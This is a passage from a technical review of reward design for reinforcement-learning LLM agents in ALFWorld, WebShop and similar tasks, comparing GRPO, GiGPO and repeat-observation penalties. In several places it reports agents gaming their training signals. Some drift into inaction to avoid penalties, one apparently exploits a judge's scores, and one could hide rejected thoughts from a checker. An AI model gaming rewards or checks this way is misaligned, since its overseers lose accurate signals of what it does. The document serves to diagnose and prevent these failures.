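As with the wasted step in the egg episode, most of the gap between A's two clicks comes from the delay (0.475) rather than the penalty (0.1). GiGPO therefore discourages wasted steps in successful attempts even without a penalty. In failed attempts, the success reward is 0 however long they take, so only the penalty counts against an invalid action.

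#### How much GiGPO helps

The table gives success rates from three groups of researchers. Within each row, GRPO and GiGPO used the same penalty. The figures from Feng and colleagues are for the version that divides by the standard deviation.

| Work and model size | ALFWorld, GRPO | ALFWorld, GiGPO | WebShop, GRPO | WebShop, GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, 1.5B | 72.8% | 86.7% | 56.8% | 65.0% |
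| Feng and colleagues, 7B | 77.6% | 90.8% | 66.1% | 72.8% |
| Li and colleagues, 1.5B | 59.4% | 90.6% | 71.6% | 71.1% |
| Li and colleagues, 7B | 78.1% | 92.7% | 71.6% | 75.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, 4B | 62.4% | 81.1% | 57.7% | 56.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, 8B | 50.9% | 80.0% | 74.0% | 78.9% |

GiGPO raised success on ALFWorld by 13 to 31 points in every comparison. On WebShop, the change ranged from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 8, so the benefit there is much less certain.

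Results on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban are inconsistent. Feng and colleagues report a rise from 67.1% to 76.9%. Chen and colleagues found that GiGPO beat GRPO by 63.8% to 28.7% with a reward only for success, but lost by 47.7% to 60.9% with their "dense" rewards, which add a point for pushing a box onto its target and subtract 0.1 for each step. The board has only one box, so the agent earns the extra point together with the success reward, and the main difference is the penalty for each step. It would be surprising if that penalty alone reversed the ranking. Chen and colleagues evaluated one trained agent per setting, so differences between training runs may explain part of the reversal.

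Since both methods had the same penalty, its presence can't explain the gains. But GiGPO also uses the penalty more precisely, because it compares an invalid action with what other agents did in the same state. A pair of runs without the penalty would show how much this matters, but Feng and colleagues don't report one. They did remove each half of the advantage in turn, and success fell substantially both times.

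GiGPO depends on finding repeated states. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the states appeared more than once throughout training. After 10 updates, over a fifth of the groups of actions taken from the same state contained ten or more actions, partly because agents were going in circles or repeating invalid actions. After 140 updates, most groups had six to eight, about one action per attempt. When no state recurs, $A^S$ is 0 and GiGPO becomes GRPO. The comparisons take about half a second of each update, which lasts roughly six minutes.

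### Keeping the penalty in proportion

GiGPO has the same scale problem as GRPO when it divides by the standard deviation. The simplest fix is to leave out the division. The eight failures then get advantages of +0.15, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.15 for zero, one, two and three invalid actions, while the one success in the other group gets +8.75. The penalty is again small compared with success, and doubling it doubles its effect on the advantages.

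Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO this way. With the 7-billion-parameter model, success rose from 72.8% to 75.2% on WebShop and from 79.2% to 85.2% on ALFWorld's two-object tasks. Overall success on ALFWorld fell slightly, from 90.8% to 90.2%. They suggest that the division exaggerates updates from very hard tasks, which would fit the example of the eight failures. But most of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs, and the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty was responsible.

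When a group's attempts differ only in their mistakes, leaving out the division makes the update weaker, but the update still favors a failed attempt with fewer mistakes over a more promising one. Leaving out the division also weakens the early learning about formatting that Wang and colleagues found useful.

#### Normalizing success and validity separately

A designer can keep the division but apply it to each reward on its own:

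$$A_i = A_i^{\text{success}} + w\,A_i^{\text{valid}}$$

The code calculates $A^{\text{success}}$ from the success rewards alone and $A^{\text{valid}}$ from the penalties alone. If all eight attempts have the same success reward, or the same penalty, it sets the corresponding term to 0. The weight $w$ now determines how much the penalties count, instead of their size.

With $w = 0.1$, the eight failures get advantages between −0.13 and +0.13 instead of −1.34 and +1.34. The method also preserves penalties that a combined reward can lose. If the only successful agent makes the only invalid action, its advantage drops from 2.65 to $2.65 - 0.1 \times 2.65 = 2.38$, whereas with a combined reward the penalty does not change its advantage.

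The weight has to be small because with $w = 1$, that agent would get $2.65 - 2.65 = 0$ and each clean failure would get $-0.38 + 0.38 = 0$, so the model would learn nothing from the one success. Separate normalization also rescales the penalties to the same values whether a group has one invalid action or twenty by the same agent. Feng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues normalize a single combined reward, so their results don't show how well separate normalization works for invalid actions.

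#### Dropping or repairing groups without a success

The training code can also discard every group in which all attempts succeed or all fail, and sample new ones. This prevents updates based on penalties alone. The code must compare success scores rather than total rewards, because otherwise the penalty for a single invalid action would make the rewards in a group of failures differ, and the code would keep the group.

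As the previous section explained, this filter lowered the success rates of both GRPO and GiGPO on ALFWorld. On WebShop, Wang and colleagues report that it raised GiGPO's success rate from 56.6% to 76.8% but lowered GRPO's from 57.7% to 46.2%. Feng and colleagues found that a filter combined with looser clipping helped both methods on WebShop, raising GRPO's success rate from 56.8% to 66.1% and GiGPO's to 75.0%.

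The filter doesn't necessarily hurt performance on ALFWorld either. Wang and colleagues combined it with GiGPO's advantages and clipping applied to whole replies instead of single tokens, and their agent solved 92.7% of the tasks. Their model had already learned much of the format by imitation, so it had less to learn from groups of failures.

Discarding a group avoids a misleading update but doesn't teach the model how to do the task. Li and colleagues repair some of these groups. They have a teacher model take over from a state that the failing agent reached, then find the earliest point from which the agent can finish alone. The agent learns from the teacher's few steps and its own successful ending. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised success on ALFWorld from 59.4% to 94.8%. Giving GRPO four more attempts at each selected group, without a teacher, raised it only to 64.3%.

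The repair applies only when all eight attempts fail with practically equal rewards. If the code subtracts penalties before comparing rewards, a group of failed attempts with different numbers of invalid actions wouldn't qualify. That group would go through the ordinary GRPO update, where the penalty alone determines the advantages. A designer who combines the two methods should therefore compare the success scores before subtracting any penalties.

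## Finding and correcting what a penalty misses or distorts

An agent can avoid almost every invalid action and still fail. Dupty and colleagues trained an agent with GiGPO and recorded 128 of its games in ALFWorld. The environment could carry out 98.0% of the agent's commands, but in the games it lost, 72% of its steps returned an observation it had already read. A penalty for invalid actions doesn't address this repetition, and the valid-action ratio doesn't measure it. The penalty can also cause failures by making an agent too cautious to attempt the task.

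### Harmless inaction

An agent that does nothing usually avoids every penalty. This shows up in the training logs as an average return that rises while the success rate stays flat, because the agent incurs fewer penalties but succeeds no more often. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, call this the inaction trap. When they trained agents on a penalty alone, with no reward for success, every run ended with a success rate of zero.

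Getting out of the trap is hard. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) explains why with a simpler case, in which a model either answers a question or declines. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses a fixed amount, and declining earns 0. The model answers with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $v$ is a number that training adjusts and $\sigma$ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. If answering earns $m$ on average, the expected reward is $\sigma(v)\,m$, and it changes with $v$ at the rate

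$$\sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))\,m$$

While $m$ is negative, training lowers $v$ and the model answers less often. The slope is $0.25m$ at an answering rate of 50% and about $0.01m$ at 1%. If the model has improved by then and $m$ is positive, the slope towards answering more is only a twenty-fifth of what it would have been at 50%. Developers often add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behavior, but this term weakens in the same way. The model therefore drifts towards answering nothing, when the best policy would be to answer the questions it is likely to get right.

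Tool use carries a similar risk. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty on tool calls early in training can teach a model to avoid tools before it has learned when they help.

Li and Shi keep the success reward as the main signal and penalize only specific bad actions that a program can detect. They don't penalize lack of progress, because the easiest way for an agent to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps at all. They pair each penalty with a credit for the matching good action, such as checking a precondition before acting. They also show the model a few scripted examples of good behavior, and they phase out the penalties and credits once it follows the rules. Without the credits and examples, the penalty didn't reliably produce agents that both succeeded and followed the rules.

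They also count productive actions per episode, which would fall if an agent were becoming passive. On TerminalBench, where agents type real shell commands, they penalized destructive commands such as deleting a whole folder. These commands are valid, since the environment would carry them out, but an agent could avoid this penalty too by doing nothing. Harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, while productive ones rose from about 4 to about 13, so the agent hadn't become passive. Its success rate was 9.7%, compared with 12.2% without the penalty, a difference within the variation between runs. Productive actions tripled without raising the success rate, so counting them doesn't replace measuring success.

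A designer can also reward the agent for acting. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives 0.1 for each turn with a valid tool call, up to a total of 1, along with 1 for success and −1 for failure. Correct formatting adds another 0.1. Because of the cap, a failed attempt earns at most 0.1, which is less than the minimum of 1 for a successful one. But when every attempt in a group fails, those with the most valid tool calls still score highest, so training can reinforce calls that achieve nothing.

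### Loops of valid actions

An agent stuck in a loop takes valid actions but keeps reading the same few observations until it runs out of steps. Dupty and colleagues show one game in which the agent goes back and forth between the fridge and the microwave, and its reasoning ignores what it has just read.

*GTR* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cuts training episodes short when an ALFWorld agent keeps repeating the same ineffective action. This saves computation and keeps long stretches of useless steps out of the training data. Dupty and colleagues penalize the repetition itself.

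#### A penalty for repeated observations

Their training code remembers every observation $o_1, \dots, o_t$ in the episode. After the next action, it compares the new observation with this memory and adds

$$r_t^{\text{repeat}} = \begin{cases} -c & \text{if } o_{t+1} \in \{o_1, \dots, o_t\} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

to the task reward. Two observations match only if their text is identical. Over an episode, the penalty adds up to $c$ times the difference between the number of observations and the number of distinct ones. For episodes of equal length, the agent therefore loses least by seeing as many different things as possible.

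This penalty also teaches the agent to avoid commands that fail, although the code never checks whether a command is admissible. Suppose the agent at the open fridge types `take egg 1 from fridge 1` and reads "Nothing happens." for the first time. That observation is new, so the agent loses nothing. If it then types `heat egg 1 with microwave 1`, it reads "Nothing happens." again and loses $c$, even though the command was different. Every later command that fails is penalized in the same way.

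The argument assumes that all failed commands return the same text and that a failed command leaves the environment unchanged, so the agent loses nothing by avoiding it. ALFWorld meets both assumptions. Software with detailed error messages doesn't meet the first, because each new message counts as a new observation. That may be acceptable if the messages are informative, but an error message that includes the time or the mistyped command would differ every time, and the agent would never be penalized for its failures. In WebShop, an impossible click returns the same page, so the penalty applies from the first such click.

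#### Choosing the weight

Dupty and colleagues tried three weights for a penalty on each repeated observation. A penalty of 1/10 of the success reward destabilized training, 1/100 gave about the same results as no penalty, and 1/40 clearly improved the results. With a success reward of 10, these penalties are 1, 0.1 and 0.25.

Even the middle value, 0.25 per repeat, is large. Around the 25th training step, the penalized agent repeated about 30 observations per episode and succeeded 11% of the time, so at that value it would lose about 7.5 points per episode and gain about 1.1. By the break-even calculation it should have stopped trying, but that calculation assumes that idling incurs no penalty. Here, typing `look` for 50 steps would return the same text almost every time and lose about 12 points. This also explains how the penalty can work despite Li and Shi's advice against penalizing a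 lack of progress. An ALFWorld agent has to type something at every step. If it could end the episode at any time, quitting early would be the easiest way to avoid repetition.

At a weight of 1/10, the same 30 repeats would subtract 30 points, three times the reward for success, which may be why training became unstable.

#### What the penalty achieved

The clearest evidence comes from two 1.5-billion-parameter agents that Dupty and colleagues trained with PPO for 100 steps. The agents had the same settings and training games, but only one had the penalty. Both were probably also penalized the usual 0.1 for invalid actions, since the other settings came from Feng and colleagues' software. The table gives results on 128 test episodes in familiar rooms unless otherwise noted.

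| Measure | No repeat penalty | Repeat penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| Success in unfamiliar rooms | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Steps with a repeated observation | 59.3% | 37.0% |
| Inadmissible commands | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Inadmissible commands after the first, per episode | 9.87 | 4.65 |
| Episodes in which the agent saw the object it needed | 76.6% | 87.5% |
| Steps per episode | 37.9 | 31.0 |

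The penalized agent began repeating fewer observations than the other agent before it began succeeding more often, which fits the explanation that a wider search leads to success. By step 50, the penalized agent repeated observations in 51.5% of its steps and the other agent in 66.1%, but both succeeded about 21% of the time. By step 100, the penalized agent succeeded in 49.3% of its training episodes and the other in 41.9%. Each setting had only one run, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

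After 300 training steps, the penalized agent solved 94.0% of ALFWorld tasks and 78.3% of WebShop tasks, compared with 86.7% and 65.0% for Feng and colleagues' GiGPO agent. Dupty and colleagues also trained their own GiGPO agent, which did better than the published one but still trailed the penalized agent by about 6 points in familiar rooms and about 12 in unfamiliar ones (82.8% against 94.5%).

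They compared the behavior of GiGPO and the penalized agent twice in ALFWorld, with very different results.

| Measure | GiGPO, first comparison | Repeat penalty, first comparison | GiGPO, second comparison | Repeat penalty, second comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 32.3 | 22.0 | 14.7 | 12.5 |
| Invalid or inadmissible actions | 4.1% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Repetition | 45.3% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 8.7% |

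The two comparisons disagree partly because they define repetition differently. The first counts a step as repetitive if either the action or the observation has occurred before, while the second counts only observations. That can't explain why GiGPO's episodes were more than twice as long in the first comparison, and Dupty and colleagues don't explain it. The second comparison is more detailed and suggests a smaller benefit. In it, a well-trained GiGPO agent is already about as good as the penalized agent at choosing admissible commands, and the penalty mainly reduces repetition. GiGPO repeated previously failed commands 19 times in 128 episodes, compared with 10 times for the penalized agent.

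The penalty didn't improve every measure. In unfamiliar rooms, the penalized agent followed a failed command with an admissible one 64.6% of the time, compared with 78.1% for GiGPO.

#### When an agent has to go back

ALFWorld's two-object tasks require the agent to put down one object, find another and return with it to the same place. This return is usually not penalized, because the place's description changes once it contains the first object. The penalized agent solved 83.9% of these tasks, compared with the 76.4% that Feng and colleagues report for GiGPO, so the penalty doesn't seem to have discouraged necessary returns.

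The penalty does apply when an agent returns to a place that looks exactly as it did before. A WebShop agent that opens one product and goes back to the search results to open another sees the same page twice. With a weight of 1/40, going back is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 2.5 percentage points. The penalty reduced repetition in WebShop only from 43.3% to 40.8%, perhaps because shopping so often involves returning to earlier pages.

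Waiting is a harder case. An agent that checks whether a file has finished uploading may read "still uploading" ten times before it can continue, and each check after the first would bring a penalty. A designer could exempt such checks or clear the memory whenever the agent completes a subgoal. The designer could also include a record of what the agent has done so far when comparing observations, so that returning to the same page with a new item in the basket doesn't count as a repeat.

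### Plans that are longer than necessary

A designer can discourage wasted steps by limiting the length of a solution, without checking for repetition. In *VIKI-R*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to plan for teams of robots. The model receives an image of the scene and writes the whole plan in one reply. It earns the accuracy reward only if the plan works and has no more steps than a reference plan.

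They call this limit a step penalty, but it doesn't penalize invalid actions. A plan with an impossible step fails whether or not the limit applies, and a working plan that is one step too long earns no more than an impossible one. Even so, accuracy on a set of difficult tasks like those in training was 8.0% without the limit and 96.0% with it. On difficult tasks in new scenes, it was 7.1% without the limit and 46.8% with it.

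The accuracy score uses the same limit. Without the limit in training, the model's plans averaged 1.97 steps longer than the reference plans, so many of them would have counted as wrong even if the robots could have completed the task. With it, they averaged 0.05 steps longer. Much of the 88-point gain may therefore reflect shorter plans rather than more plans that work, and a score for feasibility alone would have separated the two. When Kang and colleagues removed a "step reward" in a test on the full set of planning tasks, accuracy fell only from 95.2% to 92.1%. They don't explain how this reward relates to the step penalty or why its effect was so much smaller.

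A strict limit on plan length suits a planner that can see the whole scene. An agent searching a kitchen can't know how many cupboards it will have to open, so the same limit would penalize it for bad luck. The limit also doesn't help a model that can't yet produce working plans. When Kang and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning on examples, planning accuracy was still at or below 0.2% after reinforcement learning.

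### Correct format without progress

An agent can also learn to produce well-formed replies that have little to do with its situation. Wei and colleagues saw this thought collapse, mentioned in the section on penalty size, in the card game Points24 after training a 7-billion-parameter model with Zhai and colleagues' method. The agent kept writing that it should append "10" to the formula, whatever cards were on the table. A 13-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, and doubling the length of training didn't help.

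Their explanation is that the reward depends only on the action, not on whether the reasoning is correct, even though the reasoning is much longer and largely determines the action. On a hard task with few successes, training therefore has little basis for preferring good reasoning to bad.

#### Correcting the reasoning

In GTR, a second model, GPT-4o, reads the agent's reasoning at every step and corrects any errors. The agent learns to imitate the corrected reasoning while PPO trains it on the game's rewards. For Points24, GPT-4o can run a short program that finds formulas equal to 24.

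Training on the game's rewards alone slightly lowered the agent's success rate, from 3.0% to 2.5%. Imitating the corrected reasoning without reinforcement learning raised it to 11.0%, and GTR, which combines the two, raised it to 17.5%, above the 13.5% that its teacher, GPT-4o, achieved with the same program. In the image version of ALFWorld, without text descriptions of the room, GTR reached 17%, compared with 4% for training on rewards alone.

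Wei and colleagues also tried having a model score the reasoning instead of correcting it. The agent's returns rose somewhat, but its success rate didn't. With only a score, the agent gets no example of better reasoning, and the researchers suspect it also learned to exploit the scores. When they gradually reduced the corrections during training, some of the collapse returned. Training the agent to imitate corrected actions as well as corrected reasoning worked less well than imitating the reasoning alone, because GPT-4o sometimes approved an action that didn't match the reasoning before it.

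The method is expensive and depends on a good teacher. Success fell to 6.5% with the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the teacher, and to zero with a 7-billion-parameter model. In their later work on GTR-Turbo, Wei and colleagues put the additional cost of a longer Points24 run at about $308 with GPT-4o and $115 with a teacher made by merging earlier versions of the agent. They caution that the merged teacher can fail if the agent starts with a success rate below 5%.

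#### Earlier warning signs

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, found a similar collapse in small language models and looked for signs of it in the training logs. They call it the Echo Trap because the model keeps repeating phrases that once earned a reward. In PPO training on Frozen Lake, a game about crossing slippery ice, the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task dropped sharply at step 40, but the average reward didn't collapse until step 90. The size of the updates jumped suddenly at about the time of the collapse, and the model rarely recovered after such jumps.

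Their remedy is to train on the tasks where the agent's results vary most. In Frozen Lake, keeping the most variable 75% of tasks delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it. A designer should measure the spread of the success rewards alone for both the warning sign and the remedy, as with the group filter in the previous section.

Reasoning length is a less reliable sign. Wang, Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.1 for replies without the required format, but in Sokoban the average reasoning still fell from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps. The penalty can keep the tags in place but doesn't affect what the model writes between them. However, the shorter reasoning may have dropped only text that wasn't helping, since a model trained without written reasoning did about as well on ordinary Sokoban (20.7%, against 21.5% with reasoning) and better on a version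 with new symbols (26.2% against 18.8%). In a one-step gambling task, reasoning did help, raising the score from 81% to 100%.

### Penalties that reach the reasoning

Many training methods, including the usual form of GRPO, apply a reply's advantage to every token, so a penalty for a bad command also changes the reasoning before it. Suppose the agent correctly reasons that the egg is on countertop 2, then types `take egg 1 on countertop 2` when the environment expects "from". The penalty makes the correct reasoning less likely along with the wrong word. Conversely, Wang, Wang and colleagues found replies with incoherent or invented reasoning that still earned high rewards because the actions happened to work.

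A designer could apply the penalty only to the tokens of the command. This protects the reasoning when only the command's wording is wrong, but many mistakes begin in the reasoning. If the agent wrongly concludes that the egg is in the fridge, a penalty on the command alone teaches it to write a command that departs from its plan, without correcting the conclusion. GTR's corrections replace the faulty reasoning itself.

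The checker that decides whether a command is valid should read only the text between the action tags. If it searches the whole reply, it can penalize an agent for considering an impossible command and then rejecting it. The agent could avoid that penalty by leaving such thoughts out, which would make its reasoning less informative without improving its actions.

### Actions that are rarely valid

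An agent can also have a high valid-action ratio after it has stopped using an action it will need later. Zabounidis and colleagues measured this suppression for the action "descend" in the dungeon game Craftax. At the start of training, the agent chose it at a staircase with a probability of about 2.3%. Without a mask, this probability fell below 0.01% within 50 million frames and stayed below 1% for more than 100 million. It recovered only once the agent was reaching staircases often enough to relearn the action's value.

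Suppression therefore slowed training more than it reduced final performance. The unmasked agent needed 84% of its training to reach a return of 1, while the masked agent needed 63%, but their final scores differed by only about 4%. The gap in final scores would be larger in a shorter run that ended before the unmasked agent recovered.

Developers can detect this by recording the probability of each important action in the states where it is valid. For the kitchen agent, they would check how likely it is to write `heat egg 1 with microwave 1` when that command is admissible. Dupty and colleagues' results offer some indirect reassurance about language models. Their GiGPO agent issued 12 heating commands in 128 episodes, all of them admissible, and solved every heating task in familiar rooms. However, the prompt listed the admissible commands, which helps the model distinguish holding an egg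 at a microwave from holding one at an ordinary cabinet. An agent without the list might have more trouble.

If an agent is ceasing to use a necessary action, a designer can mask invalid actions early in training, include demonstrations that use the action, or start some episodes just before the agent needs it. Zabounidis and colleagues' remedy, the predicted mask, works much better if training gives more weight to errors that would change the agent's behavior. Their agent scored 43.2 with this weighting and 21.2 with a standard alternative.

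### What to measure

A training log should record how the code defines each measurement. For example, Dupty and colleagues report an invalid-action rate of 0.14% for GiGPO in WebShop, but they counted only malformed outputs there, not clicks on missing buttons. The measurements below are most useful when a designer takes them at regular intervals on the same set of test tasks.

| Measurement | How to take it | Warning sign |
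|---|---|---|
| Valid-action ratio by type of error | Count malformed outputs, inadmissible actions and repeats of failed actions separately | One type of error becomes rarer while another becomes more common |
| Success rate | Count completed tasks, ignoring penalties and partial credit | It stays flat while the average return rises |
| Repeated observations | Find the share of steps that return an observation from earlier in the episode | The share is high although most actions are valid |
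| Episode length | Record successful and failed episodes separately | Failures always reach the step limit, or the agent quits early |
| Performance without the mask or list | Run the same tasks with the mask or list removed | Success falls sharply or invalid actions return |
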